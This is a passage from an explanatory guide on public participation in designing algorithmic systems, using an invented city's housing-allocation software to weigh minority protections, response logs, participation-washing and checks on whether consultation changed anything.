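| Rule | Argument for it | Effect on the 60 households |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Every vote counts equally, and as few people as possible lose | They lose by 5,940 to 60 |
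| Weighting by how strongly people are affected | Risking an injury matters more than saving a phone call | They win only if each of their votes counts for more than 99 ordinary ones |
| Minimum guarantee | Nobody should suffer certain harms for other people's convenience | They are safe if the guarantee covers their case |
| Veto | People who could be seriously harmed should be able to refuse | They can block the letter if someone represents them |
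| Separate settings | People with different needs needn't share one rule | They can receive the letter elsewhere, if their partners don't notice |

Weighting is hard to do, though it sounds like a fair compromise. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much a rule affects them, and few councils would give one household a hundred votes. The food charity's participants gave staff the most weight because staff understood the whole operation, not because they had the most to lose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests that groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and that people should set those weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is better than leaving the weights to engineers, but a majority could still give a small group too little weight. Setting the weights before anyone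 knows which option they would favour would reduce this risk.

A veto has a different weakness, which is that it leaves the current system in place. That system ranks women too low when they hide their partners' violence. A refuge that vetoed every use of sensitive records might protect the women's privacy but leave them without a flat. If every small group had a veto, the office might also be unable to change anything.

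*Value dams and flows*, a technique from value sensitive design, is a milder version. A team drops a feature if more than a set share of people strongly object, and favours features that many people want. Herrmann and colleagues criticise it for ignoring differences in power and ethically relevant differences between groups. If the office set the limit at 5%, objections from all 60 households would not be enough to drop a feature, because they make up only 1% of the total. Polis's group-aware consensus has a similar gap, since it protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group.

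Minimum guarantees protect people however few they are, so they suit this case best. The council could decide that no message may reveal a report of danger to anyone else in the household, and then let a majority choose among the designs that comply. But it can't guarantee everything. With 900 flats a year, it could promise one to each of the 60 households in danger, but not to each of 2,000 overcrowded families. It should reserve guarantees for harms that are both serious and preventable.

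Separate settings work well for the letter. The office could ask every applicant where to send it, so that an unusual address doesn't arouse suspicion. Separate settings don't work for the ranking, because an applicant who chose to have her waiting time count double would push someone else down the list.

### Whether agreement makes a requirement right

Suppose 90% of residents agreed that people born abroad should wait two years longer for a flat. Careful sampling, honest answers and a correct count would show that most residents wanted this rule, but not that it was just. People can also agree too readily, for example when those who would object weren't consulted.

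Defenders of participation can reply that councils rarely have a better way to settle conflicts between values. If need and waiting time are both reasonable principles, no expert can prove how many years of waiting should count as much as having a child, and the council still has to decide who gets the next flat. People who lose out have good reason to accept the decision if they had a fair say, heard the arguments and can reopen the question later. In the food charity's project, every participant interviewed about the process said that the charity's openness and concern for fairness made the algorithm seem fairer.

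This reply is convincing for the choice between need and waiting time, but not for the rule about people born abroad. The reply also depends on who had a say, and the people who ate the donated food did not. A process that feels fair can still produce an unfair result. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had made it together, but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

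Lee and colleagues therefore consider limiting participation by *public reason*, the idea that rules should rest on principles everyone can accept. They acknowledge that someone would have to find an ethical way to draw the boundary. Rights and laws already set part of that boundary. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholders and executives rank the core values, but they must also consider whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether the ranking respects outside commitments such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example of the fashion shop, where elderly customers cared more about getting help than about privacy, the shop might still have to rank privacy first, or at least high enough to comply with the law.

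Laws have gaps, and a lawful rule can still be cruel, so the office should record in its register whether each requirement rests on a vote, a law or the director's judgement. In the invented city, the requirement to send the letter within five working days rests on a vote, so a later vote could change it to ten. The right to a safe address rests on the council's guarantee against serious harm, so a majority of applicants cannot vote to remove it.

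## Checking whether the consultation was sound and changed anything

The housing office's register shows where each requirement came from, but the office itself wrote the register. Councillors, journalists or tenants' associations who want to know whether the consultation made any difference need evidence that doesn't depend on the office's own account.

### Participation-washing

*Participation-washing* means presenting a process as participation to make a decision look legitimate, although the people who took part had little influence on it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against it and distinguish three kinds of participation:

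- **Work:** people produce data for a system or make up for its mistakes, often without knowing it. Anyone who has picked out photographs on a website to prove that they are human may have done this.
- **Consultation:** designers ask people for their views in short, separate episodes.
- **Justice:** designers and affected people work together over a long period on the causes of harm, for instance by creating ways to seek redress.

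In the invented city, past applicants did work by supplying the forms that train the model, and interviewees and jurors were consulted. A permanent panel of applicants with the power to halt changes to the software would come closer to justice.

Each kind can go wrong differently. Sloane and colleagues want people who do the work to be able to refuse, and to be paid if they agree. They warn that consultation can become a performance once a city requires a workshop before granting a permit, because developers then need the workshop but not the advice. Long-term partnership is hard for a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere, and talk of justice can hide the fact that nothing has changed.

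Sloane and colleagues describe data work as participation so that the people who do it get recognition and protection. Bondre, in an essay on participatory AI, objects to organisations passing off underpaid data work as community engagement. These positions are compatible. The housing office can say that it trained software on 4,000 old forms, but it cannot claim that 4,000 applicants helped design the software.

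A limited consultation can still be useful. The practitioner who told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours also said that getting 80% closer to a goal was a win. Delgado and colleagues reply that a project should specify how much say people will have, and that some participation is worse than none, for example when it exploits people or replaces something better. Two hours with applicants could improve a confusing letter, but it would be participation-washing if the office then announced that applicants had approved the software.

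Even a good consultation doesn't carry the authority of an election. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue that participation cannot replace democratic politics on matters of serious public concern. If a citizens' jury accepts that the software may read medical files, the council still has to answer to voters for allowing it.

### Whether participants recognise the summary

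The first check is to ask participants whether the office understood them. Before publishing anything, the office can send them the draft summary and the recommendations it drew from their session, and ask them privately what is wrong or missing.

Suppose 120 people took part, 50 reply, and 40 of those say that the summary is right. The office could report 80% approval (40 of 50), but only a third of the participants (40 of 120) have confirmed the summary. It should publish both figures, along with the objections of the ten who disagreed. It should also ask those ten whether it misheard them or they have changed their minds since the interview.

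OpenAI did not go back to the participants in its 2025 study to ask whether it had understood them, and acknowledges that it would have had to do so to be sure. This check is easy with a jury of 20, and for a survey of 1,000 the office could ask a random sample of respondents.

### The response log

People may recognise every word of the summary and still have no effect on the system. The second check is therefore a *response log*, which lists each recommendation, whether the office accepted, changed or refused it, and why. In the invented city, the log might look like this:

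| Recommendation | What it concerns | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy the software | Purchase | Refused after a council debate | Officers can't keep up with applications |
| Ask doctors for a yes or no instead of reading medical files | Records | Changed: the software reads the files but stores no diagnosis | Doctors reply too slowly |
| Count overcrowding for more than waiting time | Ranking rules | Refused | The supplier's contract fixes the weights |
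| Let two officers move up an applicant who is in danger | Officers' discretion | Changed: a manager reviews such requests once a month | Consistency |
| Give reasons within five working days | Letters | Accepted | Applicants need to correct mistakes |
| Let applicants choose where their letters go | Letters | Accepted | A violent partner may open them |
| Use larger type | Letters | Accepted | Older applicants asked for it |
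| Translate the instructions | Web pages | Accepted | Many applicants read another language better |

The office accepted all four recommendations about letters and web pages, but none of the four about the software and how officers use it. Because it adapted two of those four, it could still report that it had accepted or adapted six of the eight recommendations, or 75%.

The two changed recommendations also no longer serve their main purpose. The applicant who feared that a neighbour would see her file gains little if the software still reads it, and a woman in danger may not be able to wait a month. Whoever made a recommendation should be able to note in the log whether the changed version still does what they wanted.

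The council was supposed to decide the weights by 15 May, but the director had signed a contract in March that fixed them, so applicants were advising on a question that was already settled. The reasons matter as much as the answers. "Consistency" is too vague a reason for anyone to dispute. A better one would include how often two officers had reached different decisions on the same case.

None of this proves bad faith, since letters are easy to change and the advice about the software may have been worse. A log full of acceptances could be just as suspicious, because the office may have asked only about things it was happy to change. Readers should also compare the log with the jury's own report, in case the office left out a recommendation it didn't like.

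OpenAI's account of its 2025 study makes a distinction worth copying between clarifications, which fit the existing principles, and changes to the principles themselves. OpenAI also warns that it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. If the only accepted recommendations in a log are clarifications, participants have improved the wording but not the policy. If the office defers a recommendation, it should give a date for the decision so that people can distinguish the delay from a refusal.

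### Whether the design would have been the same anyway

The office can accept a recommendation without changing its plans. It may have been planning the larger type all along, for example. To find out, the team can write down its planned design and what it expects people to say before the first interview, and leave a dated copy with the council's clerk. If this draft already included larger type and the five-day deadline for letters, then at most two of the four accepted recommendations changed the design. The office should report the larger type and the deadline as confirmation of its design, which is also useful to know.

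The draft should also state the problem the team thinks it is solving. Bondre describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities, where data scientists first planned algorithms to profile individual jobseekers, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the organisation worked. Comparing two versions of the algorithm would not have revealed that disagreement.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more thorough record, a "Participation Ledger" that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone can repeat on later versions of the system. For the housing office, the test could use an invented household in which a woman hides her partner's violence but a refuge confirms the danger. Repeating it on each software update would show the office whether the system ranked her too low again,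 before the update affected real applicants.

Mushkani also examined the documents of four participatory projects on AI in cities. Three partly explained how contributions had led to changes, and the fourth didn't explain it at all. Only one explained how it paid participants. Participants may have had more influence than the documents show, but outsiders can't check.

A ledger records what developers say prompted a change, which may not be the real cause. Officials may also concentrate on filling in the fields, and a detailed record could expose the woman who reported violence. The office should keep names out of the public version and also have someone independent speak to participants. Mushkani has not yet tried the ledger in a running public service, so its benefits are still only predicted.

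Some benefits of participation won't appear in any comparison of designs. Birhane and colleagues point out that confidence, knowledge and new contacts grow slowly and are hard to measure. One researcher told Kim and colleagues about a non-profit centre that gained from a project even though it never used the algorithm in its daily work. But an office that promised people influence over its software can't offer these benefits instead.

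### What happens after launch

A consultation can change the design and still lose its effect within a year, for example, if the supplier updates the model, a new director rewrites the instructions, and nobody asks the applicants again. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) finds that projects often consult stakeholders in a single phase and leave decisions about deployment and later governance to experts. Only 3 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed kept community stakeholders involved from start to finish.

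*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 participatory AI projects, shows that participation after launch is possible. People participated in governance in 72 of the projects and in deployment in 33. These counts don't show that such participation is common, because projects had to document some way for people to influence decisions to be included, and Mushkani deliberately looked for more cases of participation in governance.

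Sometimes the builder has left, so control doesn't return to them. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had made for non-profits were no longer in use after the handover. Researchers had moved to other universities, or the non-profit had changed how it collected data. One interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of community organisations that work with AI researchers, describes one organisation that insisted on staff training and could run the system itself after its university partner left.

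People keep more control if they own something the builder needs. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. The speakers refused to let companies have the recordings and set rules for their use, because they wanted any resulting technology to benefit Māori directly. Housing applicants don't have this leverage because the office already holds their forms. Their power after launch has to come from rules the council adopts in advance.

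The last check is whether people can still object. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of AI oversight tools, found few tools for affected communities and warns that these communities may get a voice only after harm has happened. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a useful standard for auditors: every relevant group should have an easily accessible way to comment on how the system is used and monitored.

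An outsider can test this by sending the housing office a question about the ranking and timing the reply. The outsider should also find out what a complaint can change. If 30 women report the same fault and the office corrects only their 30 files, the software will make the same mistake with the next applicant. The office should decide how many similar complaints trigger a review of the rule. It should also accept complaints from people who never applied, and say who can suspend the ranking during a review. The supplier's contract has to allow these steps.

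The office could also bring its 20 jurors back for a day every six months to look at complaints, test results and planned updates. At the £105 a day that the British jurors received, their pay would come to:

20 × 2 × £105 = £4,200 a year

### Why public bodies consult, and what it costs to ignore people

The costs include paying jurors, running the meetings, answering the recommendations and testing each update. The essay on the OECD's AI policy site reports that travel, translation and participants' pay for community governance in Malawi exceeded a typical AI development budget. It uses the term "governance debt" for the lost trust or system failure that later results from neglecting such work. This is a plausible argument for spending the money, but the projects behind it are at an early stage.

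In the 2026 study by Connected by Data, eight British civil servants and participation specialists saw the budget and time given to public engagement as a sign of how much senior officials valued it. They thought that senior supporters were essential, and that showing colleagues what engagement adds would help them overcome their fear of scrutiny. They also saw the government's enthusiasm for AI as a chance to make engagement more normal. All eight had worked on participation themselves, so the study is better evidence of what helps willing officials than of why others never try.

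Connected by Data recommends starting small, giving officials career credit for this work and paying for independent evaluations. The last may be the hardest for a nervous department to accept, because an evaluator might find that the consultation changed nothing. The council could reduce the temptation to withhold such a finding by commissioning the evaluation itself and fixing the publication date before the consultation begins.

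Asking people and then ignoring them can do more harm than never asking. Participants give up their time, and some describe violence or illness to a stranger. The housing office can then cite their attendance in support of a decision they opposed. Arnstein called participation without a shift in power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". A member of a community organisation quoted in *Come to us first* said that once a system creates an expectation, "you have to do something". People who are disappointed may also refuse to take part when the next team asks. The evidence here comes from argument and interviews, which don't show how often people withdraw after a bad experience. Even so, if the office has already made every decision, it should tell residents what it has decided instead of consulting them.

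### Warning signs

Outsiders often have only a published report by which to judge a consultation. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani suggests that the report should at least state the stage at which people took part, the groups they came from, the decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. If these facts are missing, readers should treat the claim of participation as unproven. They should also save a copy of the report, because project pages can disappear.

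The signs in the table below can have innocent explanations, so each is a reason to ask for the document listed in the last column. If the organisation refuses to release it, even with names removed, that is a worse sign.

| Step | Warning sign | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the questions | The main finding is that people want the system to be fair | The full list of questions |
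| Deciding what may change | The consultation opened after the organisation signed the contract | The dated list of open decisions, and the contract |
| Choosing people | The report says how many took part but not how the organisers found them | The recruitment record, with refusals and dropouts for each group |
| Holding interviews and workshops | Every concern was already on the organisers' own list | Anonymised notes showing what people raised before they saw the list |
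| Comparing options | The report gives exact weights but no response stability | The survey text and the results of repeated questions |
| Deliberating | Nobody seems to have opposed the system | The ballot paper and any minority report |
| Voting on proposals | The report lists the winners but not the rejected statements | The starting statements and the moderation record |
| Using language models | The report cites thousands of "voices" but no response rate | A count of real people, separate from synthetic respondents |
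| Writing requirements | The rules could have come from the supplier's brochure | The register linking each rule to a quotation, and the design as it stood before the consultation |
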